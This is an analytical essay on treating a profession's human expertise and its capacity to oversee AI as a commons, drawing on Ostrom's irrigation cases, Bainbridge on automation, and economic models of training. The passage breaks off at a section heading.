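# Governing Human Expertise and Oversight Capacity as a Commons

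## Ostrom's rules for shared resources and the expertise they might protect

In everyday use, a commons is something that many people use and none of them owns alone, such as a village pasture, a fishing ground, or an irrigation canal. Economists and political scientists have long asked why some of these resources collapse while others last for centuries. A similar question arises about skilled people, because the experts in a profession work for many employers, any employer with the money can hire them, and somebody has to train their successors.

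Suppose ten hospitals in one region all need experienced radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Radiologists become good at the job by reading thousands of routine scans as juniors while senior colleagues correct them. Then software becomes available that reads routine scans well and cheaply. A hospital that buys it can cut its junior posts and still hire experienced radiologists whom other hospitals trained. This is sensible for that hospital, but if all ten do it, the region will eventually have few people who have read enough scans by themselves to notice when the software is wrong.

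A field's pool of expertise is the people who can do and judge its work without automated help. The pool regenerates through the hiring, practice and supervision that produce new experts to replace those who leave. The hospitals are drawing on the pool while neglecting its regeneration, which looks much like overusing a pasture or failing to maintain a canal. How similar the cases are depends on the kind of economic good that expertise is.

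### Common-pool resources and public goods

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the commons, supplied the standard vocabulary. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people out of it is costly, though not impossible. What one user takes from it, such as fish from a fishery, is no longer available to others.

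It is hard to exclude people from either a public good or a common-pool resource, but one person's use of a public good, such as Ostrom's example of a weather forecast, leaves no less for anyone else. Both kinds of good are open to free riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to its upkeep, but only a common-pool resource can be used up. Ostrom's examples of common-pool resources include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers as well as fisheries and forests, so the term is not limited to natural resources.

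Ostrom distinguished the resource system, a stock, from the units people take out of it, a flow. In a fishery, the stock is the fishing ground and the flow is the tons of fish landed each year. A renewable resource lasts as long as people withdraw from it, on average, no faster than it replenishes itself. For the hospitals, the stock would be the region's radiologists and the flow would be the hours of expert work the hospitals get from them. An hour that a radiologist spends at one hospital is unavailable to the other nine.

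Users of such a resource therefore have two jobs. Appropriation is taking units from the resource, which requires dividing a limited flow without waste or fights. Provision is building and maintaining the stock, which requires getting people to contribute when they will benefit even if they don't. Ostrom argued that the two are linked, because farmers who think the water is shared unfairly will not help clean the canal.

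Hospitals that stop training juniors are failing mainly at provision, so the usual stories about people overusing a commons are not the closest parallel. A closer one is the group of nine Philippine irrigation associations, called *zanjeras*, that Ostrom described from fieldwork by Robert Siy. Their members have to rebuild a river dam that floods keep damaging, and the work is heavy and sometimes dangerous. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and turned up for about 94% of them. The associations received water roughly in proportion to the labour and materials they had contributed. So people do sometimes maintain a shared stock even when it takes a lot of hard work, contrary to what a well-known argument suggests.

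### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

That argument comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who imagines a pasture open to all in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). War, poaching and disease may keep the herds small for centuries, but eventually the land is full. Each herdsman then considers adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1, but the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, then another, and so does everyone else, until the pasture is ruined.

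The same calculation applies to the hospitals, here with invented figures. Suppose cutting a junior post saves a hospital 1 unit but costs the region 3 units in later shortages, spread evenly over the ten hospitals. The hospital that makes the cut bears only 0.3 units of that cost, so it comes out 0.7 ahead whatever the other nine do. If all ten make the cut, each saves 1, loses 3 and ends up 2 behind. In general, if a cut saves one hospital *s* and costs all *n* hospitals together *c*, that hospital gains when *s* is greater than *c/n*, and the group loses when *s* is less than *c*. A cut that saves between *c/n* and *c* therefore benefits the hospital but harms the group, and this range widens as the number of hospitals grows.

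Hardin thought the herdsmen could not stop overgrazing by themselves. In a later encyclopedia essay for Econlib, he wrote that even herdsmen who understand the long-run damage are generally powerless to prevent it without some means of coercion. His remedies were government regulation or private property.

Ostrom's reply was largely empirical. She observed that neither states nor markets have consistently kept natural resources productive, and that some communities have managed theirs for centuries with institutions that resemble neither. She did not deny that a resource with no limits on entry tends towards ruin, but she objected to the assumption that users must take the rules as given. Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University, argues in Scientific American's *The Tragedy of the Commons, Revisited* that Hardin confused open access, where there are no constraints, with a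 commons, where a community shares a resource on terms that it sets.

Ostrom recognized that this leaves a puzzle. Writing good rules takes effort and enforcing them takes more, but everyone benefits whether or not they helped. We would expect people who cannot solve the first free-riding problem to fail at these two as well. Yet Ostrom (2008) reported in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions* that some resource users solve all three while others do not, which raises the question of how the successful ones manage it.

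### Who watches whom in Valencia

The plain around Valencia, in eastern Spain, gets little rain. Its farmers irrigate from the river Turia through eight main canals, and most of their farms are smaller than a hectare. Eighty-four irrigators from two of the canals met at a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules, some of which were old customs.

In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along a channel take water in a fixed order, from head to tail. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he misses his turn, he waits for the next round. He cannot know exactly when the water will reach him, because that depends on the flow and on the needs of everyone ahead of him. As the time approaches, he finds work to do near the canal.

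Under this arrangement, farmers do much of the policing just by taking their turns. The next farmer in line waits at his gate and has good reason to watch the one before him. His presence discourages his neighbour from running late, while his neighbour's discourages him from starting early. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol the canals, and they watch the ditch-riders too. The syndic, the canal's elected chief executive, is in charge of the ditch-riders. He must own and farm land that the canal serves, and he can lose his job if he allocates water unfairly.

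Anyone with a grievance against a farmer, a ditch-rider or the syndic can bring it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court held outside the cathedral. The judges are the syndics of the canals, except the one whose canal is in dispute. There are no lawyers, many people watch, and the court decides on the spot. It still meets every Thursday at noon, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency.

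To find out what a first offence cost, Ostrom turned to Castellón, a nearby irrigation district with a similar structure, where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The fines were a few pennies at most, and they varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's ability to pay. Two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear only once in that year's book.

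Ostrom also roughly estimated how often people cheated. About 1,000 households with a turn every two weeks would have had some 25,000 chances a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8%. Guards must have missed some, but even four times that rate would be only about 3%. The calculation relies on an assumed rotation period and on a neighbouring district, so it supports the claim that cheating was uncommon better than it supports any exact rate. It also cannot separate the effect of small fines from that of constant watching. The history is somewhat disputed too, and Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, calls for updating the accounts of these irrigation districts by Ostrom and the scholars she relied on.

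The low fines surprised Ostrom. She had studied the police for 15 years, and the economics of crime had taught her that a penalty must outweigh the expected gain from breaking the law. In many self-governed commons, the first penalty is far smaller than that gain. Ostrom came to see it mainly as a way to show offenders that other people notice cheating, and so would notice anyone else's too. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer with a dying crop would mostly cause resentment. If he keeps offending, the penalties can rise, in some communities to banishment.

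In Ostrom's view, most farmers will keep the rules as long as they believe that most others are keeping them, because nobody wants to be the only one making sacrifices. By monitoring, farmers can check whether that belief is still true. Monitoring therefore benefits the person who does it as well as the group, which is a large part of Ostrom's answer to the puzzle about enforcement.

### The eight design principles

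Ostrom recalled spending weeks searching her cases for the specific rules that made a commons last. She failed because the rules differed too much. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a regulation of 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, a rule that would not help irrigators. So she looked for more general features, which she called design principles. Here are the principles and what each one does in Valencia.

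| Design principle | What it does in Valencia |
|---|---|
| 1. Clearly defined boundaries | Ties the right to water to particular plots, so that owners of dry land have no claim |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to costs | Gives water in proportion to land, charges the largest users the most, and changes the procedure in a drought |
| 3. Collective choice | Lets the farmers who live under the rules revise them and elect the canal's officials |
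| 4. Monitoring by users or by people answerable to them | Puts the next farmer in line, the ditch-riders and the syndic within sight of one another |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Keeps an honest farmer's lapse cheap (on the evidence of Castellón's books) |
| 6. Cheap, quick conflict resolution | Brings a quarrel over water before the Thursday court within days |
| 7. Recognition of the right to organize | Leaves daily enforcement to the farmers, without outside officials taking it over |
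| 8. Nested enterprises, for larger systems | Has each canal run its own affairs while the syndics jointly decide when low-water rules begin |

The eighth principle is close to a broader idea in Ostrom's work, polycentric governance, in which many decision-making bodies with overlapping areas or tasks each make and enforce some of the rules. In Valencia, the canal communities, the joint meeting of syndics and the public authorities all have a say, and none controls everything.

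Applying Ostrom's list to radiologists calls for two cautions. She called it "quite speculative" in 1990 and would not claim that the principles were necessary for success, although later researchers have tested them in the field and the laboratory. She also drew them from places that had other advantages. The populations were stable, people cared about their reputations, and farmers expected their children to inherit the land, so a costly repair today would benefit their own families. She contrasted village fishers, who hope their grandchildren will work the same waters, with the crews of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish are gone. A hospital that can always recruit from elsewhere is somewhat like the trawler crews.

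Ostrom also warned that closing the boundary is not enough, because a limited group can still exhaust a resource unless it restricts what members take or requires them to contribute to upkeep. Licensed professions already have a boundary, since outsiders may not practise, but that alone doesn't oblige any employer to train anyone.

### Automation and the human backup

A decline in skill is harder to see than silt building up in a neglected canal, particularly while a machine is doing the work. Unaided skill is how well a person performs with the automated aid switched off, and deskilling is the loss of that skill after the person comes to rely on automation. Oversight capacity is the ability of the available people to detect and correct errors in automated work. A hospital could have excellent results for years with the software running, even as its oversight capacity shrank.

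The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated as much as they could and left a human operator to watch the system and take over if it failed. She pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may be, in effect, an inexperienced one. He takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than average at a time when he has less than he used to.

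Knowledge has the same weakness. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They forget what they are taught in a classroom if they do not practice it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, skills that "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." The hospitals have the same problem, since their senior staff learned before the software arrived and their junior staff did not. A pool of expertise can therefore shrink both because experienced people get rusty and because new people never become skilled.

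Watching the machine is no substitute for doing the work. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. She also asked on what basis an operator could overrule a computer that the plant installed because it makes better decisions than the operator.

She proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them time on a simulator. A modern name for the first remedy is a practice floor, a minimum amount of work that people must do without automated help. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise.

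Bainbridge wrote about the design of a plant and the work of its operators. She did not ask what happens when one plant pays for its operators' practice and another hires them away. Ostrom's farmers had a version of this problem and solved it with rules. Could similar rules keep a profession's shared expertise from declining when each employer gains by neglecting it?

Existing professions offer four mechanisms to try. Professional bodies could play the role of the canal communities by deciding who may practise and requiring those who benefit from expertise to help renew it. Recency-of-practice rules, which require a stated amount of recent work in the field to hold a licence, could serve as a provision rule, although they may do little for unaided skill if they count hours worked with the software running. Practitioners, or people answerable to them, would provide mutual monitoring by checking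 one another's work and conduct, as the farmers do at the gates. Graduated sanctions would give a radiologist who fell short on practice, or a hospital that fell short on training, a small first penalty, like the few pennies charged in Castellón, and heavier ones if nothing changed.

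## Conceptual analysis: does a profession's expertise behave like a commons?

Rules that keep a canal in repair will help a profession only if its expertise resembles a canal in the relevant ways. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026), published online in *Human Resource Development Review* in July 2026, makes the most direct argument that it does. Nolan Lovett, of NATO Special Operations University in Belgium, uses other people's findings rather than new data to build a theory of how a whole profession could lose its ability to produce experts without any employer intending it.

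### How the pool could run down

Lovett finds that a pool of expertise has three features of a commons. All organizations depend on it, even those that employ few experts, because regulators and outside consultants come from the same pool. They cannot easily stop one another from benefiting, so a bank that trains no analysts can hire those its competitors trained. And the pool degrades if organizations keep drawing on it while cutting the junior jobs that renew it.

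Until recently, Lovett argues, nobody had to think about renewing a profession's expertise. Employers hired juniors because they had junior work to do, and experts emerged as a by-product, which he calls "accidental alignment." Most professions never needed a rule requiring anyone to hire beginners, unlike irrigators, who have to organize the upkeep of their canals. Economists since Gary Becker have expected employers to spend too little on skills that workers can take to a rival, but junior work kept some training going. AI can now do much of that work.

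The damage can happen in two ways. An employer may abolish junior posts because AI does the tasks. Or it may keep the juniors, who use AI to turn out work that once took years of experience, and who skip the struggle with hard problems through which people acquire judgement. The loss of learning is harder to detect than the loss of posts, because the number of juniors on the payroll can look perfectly healthy. From there Lovett draws a causal chain with six steps:

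1. Employers use AI for entry-level work and cut the posts.
2. The juniors who remain produce good work with AI but do not learn to do it themselves.
3. Each new cohort acquires less deep knowledge of the field, while the accounts show a gain in efficiency.
4. People become worse at spotting subtle errors in what the AI produces.
5. Risk grows across the field, because AI use is spreading while human checking becomes less reliable.
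6. Nobody notices the risk until there is a crisis, because people still catch the obvious errors.

Lovett estimates that becoming an expert takes 5 to 20 years, so posts that employers cut from 2023 onwards would lead to a shortage of experienced people between about 2030 and 2045. Until then, employers will find plenty of experts on the labour market, whom other employers trained years ago.

Lovett does not expect this everywhere. An occupation is more vulnerable when AI can do the tasks on which novices used to learn, and when the work splits easily into separate pieces. It is less vulnerable when regulators demand documented expertise and supervised practice, when mistakes have immediate and catastrophic results, and when a strong professional association can enforce standards of training. He rates software engineering, financial analysis and legal research as highly vulnerable on these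 five factors, and expects slower decline in medicine and engineering.

The factors are useful as a checklist, but Lovett does not weight them, so they cannot settle mixed cases such as radiology and law. In radiology, software can read routine scans and each scan is a separate task, but the field is also heavily regulated and has strong professional bodies. Lovett names law among the professions that regulation protects, but also puts legal research among the most exposed occupations. Both claims may be right, because a licence to practise law governs who may advise a client but does little to preserve the research that junior lawyers used to do.

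### The Validation Tether

A shrinking pool of expertise would matter less if people could supervise AI without deep knowledge of the field. Lovett's central argument, which he calls the Validation Tether, is that they can't, because checking AI output well requires the expertise that using AI may erode.

Lovett distinguishes two kinds of checking. Surface validation means checking that a document is coherent, plausible and correctly formatted, and people can learn it by working with AI. Substantive validation means recognizing that a plausible answer is wrong. For example, a doctor may have to notice that a recommendation fits the symptoms but ignores something about the patient, and a software engineer may have to notice that a program runs correctly today but will be very hard to maintain. Bainbridge described a similar difficulty for the operators of an automated plant. Lovett extends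 it to a whole profession, where an employer short of good checkers may find that other employers have none to spare.

The distinction is sensible, but the experiments Lovett cites support it only partly. Vicente and Matute (2023) gave people biased recommendations from an AI system. Although 80.7% of participants noticed errors, people kept following the bad advice and repeated its biases after the AI was gone. Lovett reads this as surface validation working and substantive validation failing. He also reads it as people deferring to the system as an authority, which fits the 80.7% figure better. The remedy depends on the explanation, because people who cannot recognize an error need more practice, while those who recognize it but defer need the confidence or permission to overrule a machine.

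Lovett also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants. AI improved the consultants' work on tasks within its abilities but worsened it on a task outside them, and the consultants could not reliably tell which was which. But these were elite consultants who had learned their trade without generative AI, so eroded expertise cannot explain their failure. This suggests that expertise alone doesn't make someone a good checker. A more direct test, roughly of the kind Lovett proposes, would be to plant plausible errors in AI output and see whether people with more unaided skill catch more of them.

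### What Lovett claims to have shown

Lovett sorts his claims by how well the evidence supports them and treats three findings as established. The first is that early-career employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, as payroll data show. The second is that people who perform better with AI lose that advantage when they lose access to it, and some, such as doctors performing colonoscopies, have then done worse than before they used it. The third is that many workers do not actively check what AI gives them.

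Lovett says that both the Validation Tether and the claim that these changes add up to a commons problem are derived from theory, with indirect support. The depletion itself is a prediction, and he says that the pool remains healthy in most professions today. Nobody has yet shown that later cohorts are worse at catching errors, that the five factors sort occupations correctly, or that any form of governance would help.

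Even so, he overstates the evidence when he describes a widespread reduction in checking. In one survey he cites, 60% of employees said they trusted AI output enough not to check it routinely. A survey taken once cannot show a decline, and this one does not measure whether those employees could have found the errors. In another, 40% of full-time employees said they had received flawed AI-generated work in the past month. They must have noticed the flaws to report them, so this is at least as much evidence that people can still check as it is evidence of a decline.

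Lovett also reports contrary findings. A study of Danish workers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. In a diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors performed better with AI when the workflow made them engage with the AI's reasoning. Lovett concludes that whether AI builds or erodes expertise depends on how employers design the work, which means that rules could help but also that decline is not automatic.

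### What kind of good is expertise?

An obvious objection is that knowledge does not run out. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the comparison with traditional commons but argues that there is a fundamental difference, because one person's use of knowledge, unlike their use of a river or a field, does not reduce what is left for others. A radiologist who explains how to recognize a tumour still knows how to recognize it.

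Ostrom considered the problem herself in *Artifacts, Facilities, And Content* (Hess and Ostrom, 2001), written with her Indiana University colleague Charlotte Hess. They gave common knowledge as an example of a public good and a library as an example of a common-pool resource. They also separated the ideas in a book from the book itself, and both from the library that stores it. Unlike ideas, a library deteriorates unless somebody pays for its upkeep.

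Frischmann and two other law professors, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg, developed this work into a method for studying how communities share knowledge. *Knowledge Commons* (Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, 2018) assumes that knowledge cannot be depleted. The usual danger is therefore that too little of it gets produced, because people may not bother to produce it if they expect others to free ride on their work. *Knowledge Commons* adds that producing and using knowledge takes money, time and labour, which do run out. In research on rare diseases, for instance, researchers and patients may be few or widely scattered, and money and time may be short.

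"A profession's expertise" covers several things that differ in just these ways.

| Part of a profession's expertise | Does use leave less for others? | Is it hard to exclude people? | Closest type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge, such as textbooks and guidelines | No | Usually | Public good |
| An hour of an expert's work | Yes | No, the employer pays for it | Private good |
| The supply of trained people whom any employer may recruit | Yes, a person hired full time is unavailable elsewhere | Yes, an employer that trains people cannot easily keep rivals from hiring them | Common-pool resource |
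| The assurance that somebody in the field could catch a serious error | No | Yes | Public good |

Lovett conflates the experts themselves with the general assurance that experts exist. He calls the pool non-rivalrous in access, which is true of the assurance, but elsewhere describes employers appropriating from a shrinking pool, which is true of the people. How the pool is classified matters because it affects which rules would work. A boat that catches a fish leaves one fewer in the sea, but a hospital that hires a radiologist from its neighbour leaves the region with as many radiologists as before. The shortage comes from training too few people.

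The main failure is one of provision, so Hardin's pasture, which Lovett uses as his model, suggests the wrong remedy. A limit on how many experts each employer may hire, like a catch limit in a fishery, would not produce any new experts, but a duty to contribute to training could.

Senior staff's time, however, can be overused. A senior radiologist who spends an hour checking software cannot spend that hour correcting a junior. If a hospital that trains nobody recruits her from one that does, the number of experts stays the same but the region's capacity to train falls. So hiring can harm regeneration after all, and rules about training would have to protect supervisors' time as well as junior posts.

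Madison and colleagues use "commons" to mean the way a community governs a resource, not the resource itself. By that definition, experienced software engineers are a shared resource but hardly a commons, because no community governs how the field replaces them. Their situation is closer to open access, where, Hess and Ostrom argued, nobody has an incentive to invest in improvements.

### Employers automate, but professional bodies license individuals

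In Valencia, the farmers who took the water also elected the officials and paid for the upkeep. A profession divides these powers among different groups, and this is the most serious obstacle to governing it the way the irrigators Ostrom studied governed their canals.

Hess and Ostrom listed five rights that people may hold over a shared resource: to enter it, to take units from it, to manage it, to exclude others, and to sell the rights of management and exclusion. In most common-property systems, the users hold all of them except the right to sell. In radiology, hospitals take the units, which are hours of expert work, and manage that work, including deciding which scans a junior reads and which go to software. The professional body's main power is exclusion, since it decides who may practise. It governs individual radiologists, who do not usually decide what their hospital automates.

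Suppose the professional body requires every radiologist to read 500 scans a year without software to keep a licence. A radiologist whose hospital sends every scan through the software first cannot comply. Unlike a farmer in Castellón who was fined for opening an irrigation gate, she is penalised for her employer's decision, and the hospital loses nothing until it runs short of licensed staff.

A licence still gives the professional body some indirect power. If the law requires a licensed radiologist to sign every report, hospitals need licensed staff and must let them meet the licence's conditions. But that power weakens as software reduces the number of radiologists a hospital needs, and it does not exist in occupations where people can work without a licence. Lovett thinks Ostrom's eight principles apply most directly to professional associations, but he concedes that associations in technology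 and financial analysis, which are among the fields he considers most vulnerable, have less capacity to use them.

A more basic mismatch concerns who makes the rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that this is what most sharply separates a commons from a firm. Most of the people affected can take part in a commons, whereas the owners decide in a firm. Owners usually make the decision to automate, even when it affects the whole profession.

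One way around this is to make employers members of the commons, and firms have sometimes formed one. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment* (Madison, Frischmann and Strandburg, 2010) describes the Associated Press, a cooperative that American news organizations own. A local paper could not afford to cover every story its readers wanted, and rivals could easily copy what it did cover, so members contributed their local reports and used everyone else's. Nearly all American aircraft manufacturers pooled their patents in 1917, with the government's help, because licensing even one patent from a competitor might have made an aircraft too expensive to build.

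Hospitals could share the cost of training in the same way, but it would be harder. A newspaper gives up relatively little by sharing a story it has already written, whereas a hospital that trains a junior for its neighbours pays for years of supervision. Competition law may also be an obstacle. Hess and Ostrom recount that when fishing unions on the American coasts tried to limit entry and catches in the 1950s, the Justice Department successfully prosecuted them under antitrust law. An agreement among employers about how many people to hire and train could attract similar suspicion, even if its purpose were good.

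### A pool with shallow places

This analysis has so far treated the profession as a single pool with the same institutions throughout. Reda Sadki of The Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, replied to Lovett in *Health workforce development in the Age of Intelligence* (August 2026) that in global health the pool is layered, and thinnest where institutions are weakest.

He compares two composite figures. One manages a national health programme in Nigeria or Ghana. Her formal training counted towards promotion, and a mentor sent her outbreak investigation back for revision. The other is a district immunization officer three administrative levels below. She attended a two-day workshop four years ago, at the end of a chain in which each level trains the next, and has since worked out on her own why children in three settlements kept missing their vaccinations.

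At the upper level, Sadki finds something close to a working commons. Field epidemiology programmes across Africa give people two years of mentored practice and aim for one mentor for every five trainees. Former trainees become mentors, as members of Zambia's first cohort did for its third. These programmes are fragile too, and a 2024 assessment of Ghana's programme found limited money for mentoring. At lower levels, licensing, supervision and professional networks are weaker, so three of Lovett's five factors offer less protection. Sadki expects depletion to begin at the bottom, where few people are checking for it.

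Lovett's account of disappearing junior jobs hardly applies to the district officer, because employers cannot cut a training post that never existed. But AI could take from her the unsupervised problem-solving through which she became good at her job. A rule that protected only formal traineeships would not protect this way of learning.

Sadki also thinks Lovett underrates deference. He says health agencies often dismiss frontline workers' observations as anecdote, and a worker who has learned that her observations don't count is unlikely to challenge a fluent AI. He doesn't measure this, but it fits the experiment in which most people noticed the AI's errors and followed it anyway. If he is right, a district officer could have all the skill she needs to work without AI and still be a poor check on it. Sadki recommends his own foundation's peer-review exercises as part of the solution, so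 his figures for what they achieve need independent evidence.

### Will anyone still need human checkers?

Lovett assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight in consequential work. If AI becomes reliable enough to work alone, he writes, the problem changes from lost expertise to lost jobs. Much of his argument depends on that assumption, and there is a good case against it.

Lovett's own evidence shows that human checkers are not very good. They follow advice they know to be flawed, and Bainbridge noted that they cannot concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. A second AI system could examine every scan at any hour, at little extra cost. Nobody keeps a reserve of people skilled in long division in case calculators fail. Making radiologists practise without software, or giving routine scans to juniors, might even worsen care for today's patients to preserve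 a skill that nobody will use.

Timing strengthens the case. Sadki cites a forecast, known as the San Francisco Consensus, that AI will reason at expert levels within three to six years, between 2029 and 2032. The shortage of human experts that Lovett predicts would begin in about 2030 and might not be felt until 2045. If both are right, machines could replace the missing experts at about the time employers began to notice the shortage.

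Lovett's philosophical reply to this line of thought is weak. He draws on Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can put into words, and infers that checking requires a kind of knowledge that AI cannot transmit. But modern AI systems learn largely from examples, so they can acquire a skill that nobody has put into words, though testing is needed to establish whether they have.

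Human experts are hardest to replace in testing. In a made-up example, software misreads 20 of every 1,000 scans, and a second system that checks its work misses 10% of those errors, so two get through. If the two systems learned from similar data and tend to fail on the same scans, the second might miss 60% of the errors, and 12 would get through. People have shared blind spots too, so the second system's miss rate should be compared with a radiologist's on the same errors. To make that comparison, a hospital needs to know the correct readings. Sometimes a biopsy or the patient's later history supplies them, but often the best available standard is the judgement of experienced radiologists who have not seen the software's conclusions.

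Sadki gives a small recent example of automated checking. His foundation's AI-assisted research process held back two finished reports because a check could not match 17 quotations, character by character, with the original records. This supports the optimists in one respect, because catching the errors took no expertise. It also suggests that AI-assisted work still contains errors that a careful reader of the finished report might never suspect. But a match between quotation and record does not establish that the quotation supports the report's conclusion. Another AI system might be able to judge that well, but somebody would have to test its judgments.

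Better AI checkers may therefore reduce the number of experts a field needs, but not to zero. A region might need a few dozen people to test the systems instead of hundreds to read scans. Maintaining the smaller group could be harder, because hospitals would have little ordinary work for them to learn from and somebody would have to pay specifically for their practice.

Training human checkers can be worthwhile for a region even if they will probably be obsolete. It is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *C* is the cost of training them, *p* is the probability that they will be needed, and *L* is the loss from lacking them if they are. Even if *p* is only 10%, training is worthwhile if the loss would be more than ten times the cost. Since experts take 5 to 20 years to train, a region that guesses wrong cannot quickly correct the mistake.

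This argument for insurance does not apply where errors do little harm or are noticed at once. It weakens as *p* falls, or if spending the same money on better automated checks would prevent more harm. A single employer also has much less reason to act than all employers together. If one of ten hospitals pays the whole cost of training and bears a tenth of the loss, then at the same 10% probability the total loss must exceed a hundred times the cost before training pays for that hospital. The more confident hospitals become that AI will soon need no checking, the less likely any of them is to train people in case it still does.

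## Formal models of why organizations let expertise run down

Long before AI, economists studied employers' reluctance to train workers as part of a broader question about who pays for skills. In the 1960s Gary Becker distinguished firm-specific training from general training. Firm-specific training, such as learning one hospital's record system, makes a worker more productive only at her present employer. General training, such as learning to read scans, makes her equally productive elsewhere. Nearly all the training that makes someone an expert in her field is general.

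General training creates a poaching problem. Suppose a hospital spends $50,000 teaching a junior to read scans. Rival hospitals, which have spent nothing, will offer her a wage that reflects her skill, and the first hospital must match it or lose her. Either way, it doesn't get its $50,000 back. Becker concluded that firms in a competitive labour market would not pay for general training, but that trainees would have reason to, because they earn higher wages later. The junior can pay by accepting low wages while she learns. If she can't afford to, there will be too little training.

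Many firms do pay for general training. Later economists explained this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. Margaret Stevens argued in 1994 that when only a few firms can use a skill, they do not bid wages up to its full value, so the firm that trained a worker keeps part of the return. But a firm that hires the worker away also gains, and the training firm ignores that gain when it decides how much to train. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued in 1998 that an employer knows more than its rivals about how good its workers are, so rivals bid cautiously. The employer can then pay trained workers less than they produce and recover the cost of training.

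Junior work also helps pay for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. That revenue lets the firm recover the cost of training her before she is skilled enough for a rival to poach. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the revenue, but training her costs just as much.

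### When junior work stops paying for training

Whether the bargain survives depends on how AI affects experts as well as beginners. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model one expert who trains one novice. Kellogg Insight's *Are apprentices an endangered species* explains that the novice has no money for lessons and cannot simply promise to pay later. The expert therefore stretches out the training to get more work from the novice. AI reduces the expert's profit by making a beginner's work less valuable, but it may also increase that profit by making an advanced apprentice more productive.

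Garicano and Rayo compare these effects using a single number, the expertise leverage ratio. Their version for the Centre for Economic Policy Research defines it as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below *e* there is no such guarantee. The expert has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it altogether.

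Suppose, for illustration, that a graduate produces $300 of work an hour and a novice who can just beat the AI produces $100. The ratio is 3, so training is viable. If the AI improves until a novice must produce $150 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. To guarantee that training is viable again, AI would also have to raise the graduate's output above about $408 an hour. A profession could therefore lose its apprenticeships even as its experts became much more productive, if AI improved faster at beginners' work.

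Juniors may also keep their jobs but learn from worse teachers. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. A novice acquires the skill of the expert she works beside, and each working expert has several novices, so the best experts spread their methods widely. Many novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against future earnings because a lender cannot repossess a skill. They can offer only their labour, which automation makes less useful.

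Suppose software halves the routine work of a leading radiologist, so she keeps only two of her four juniors. The other two find jobs with a less able radiologist who previously could not attract any. Employment has not fallen, and the region's radiologists read more scans than before. But two juniors now learn from a worse mentor and will become worse mentors as a result. Ide shows that this can slow economic growth and even leave people worse off overall, counting later generations. Requiring hospitals to keep a fixed number of junior posts would not prevent it.

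The effect reverses if software saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more juniors in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that the evidence does not yet show where the affected juniors go. The model's assumption that a novice becomes as good as her mentor makes the choice of mentor matter more than it would if juniors learned a good deal from their cases or from one another.

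### Twenty firms that each gain by automating

The earlier calculation for ten hospitals left out penalties and the passage of time. A fuller example, also with invented numbers, has twenty firms whose juniors practise on routine work. A firm that automates that work saves 100, but the resulting shortage of experts costs every firm, including itself, 12.

Like the hospitals, each firm gains by automating, regardless of what the others do. Here the gain is 100 − 12 = 88. If all twenty automate, each saves 100 but bears twenty costs of 12, or 240 in total, so it ends up 140 worse off than if none had automated.

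An expected penalty above 88 removes the incentive to automate. If an inspector catches only 40% of the firms that automate, the penalty must exceed 88 ÷ 0.4 = 220. The few pennies that farmers paid in Castellón would make no difference to firms that weigh only these sums. If small first penalties work, it must be by changing what firms expect of one another, as Ostrom thought, which this calculation leaves out.

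Agreement is harder when the losses come later than the savings. Suppose the savings arrive now and the losses in ten years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a future loss of 240 is worth about 147 today, so universal automation still leaves each firm about 47 worse off. At 10%, the loss is worth about 93, and each firm comes out about 7 ahead. The collective loss disappears at any rate above roughly 9.1%.

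Experts will be equally scarce in ten years whichever discount rate the firms use. But firms whose investors expect a 10% return may sincerely believe they have no collective problem, and they would vote against a rule to solve it. A professional body or a government that used 5% would disagree with them about the same facts. So giving employers more say in a profession's rules could bring in the people who control training without producing a rule that protects it.

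### Why a better checker can leave weaker human skills

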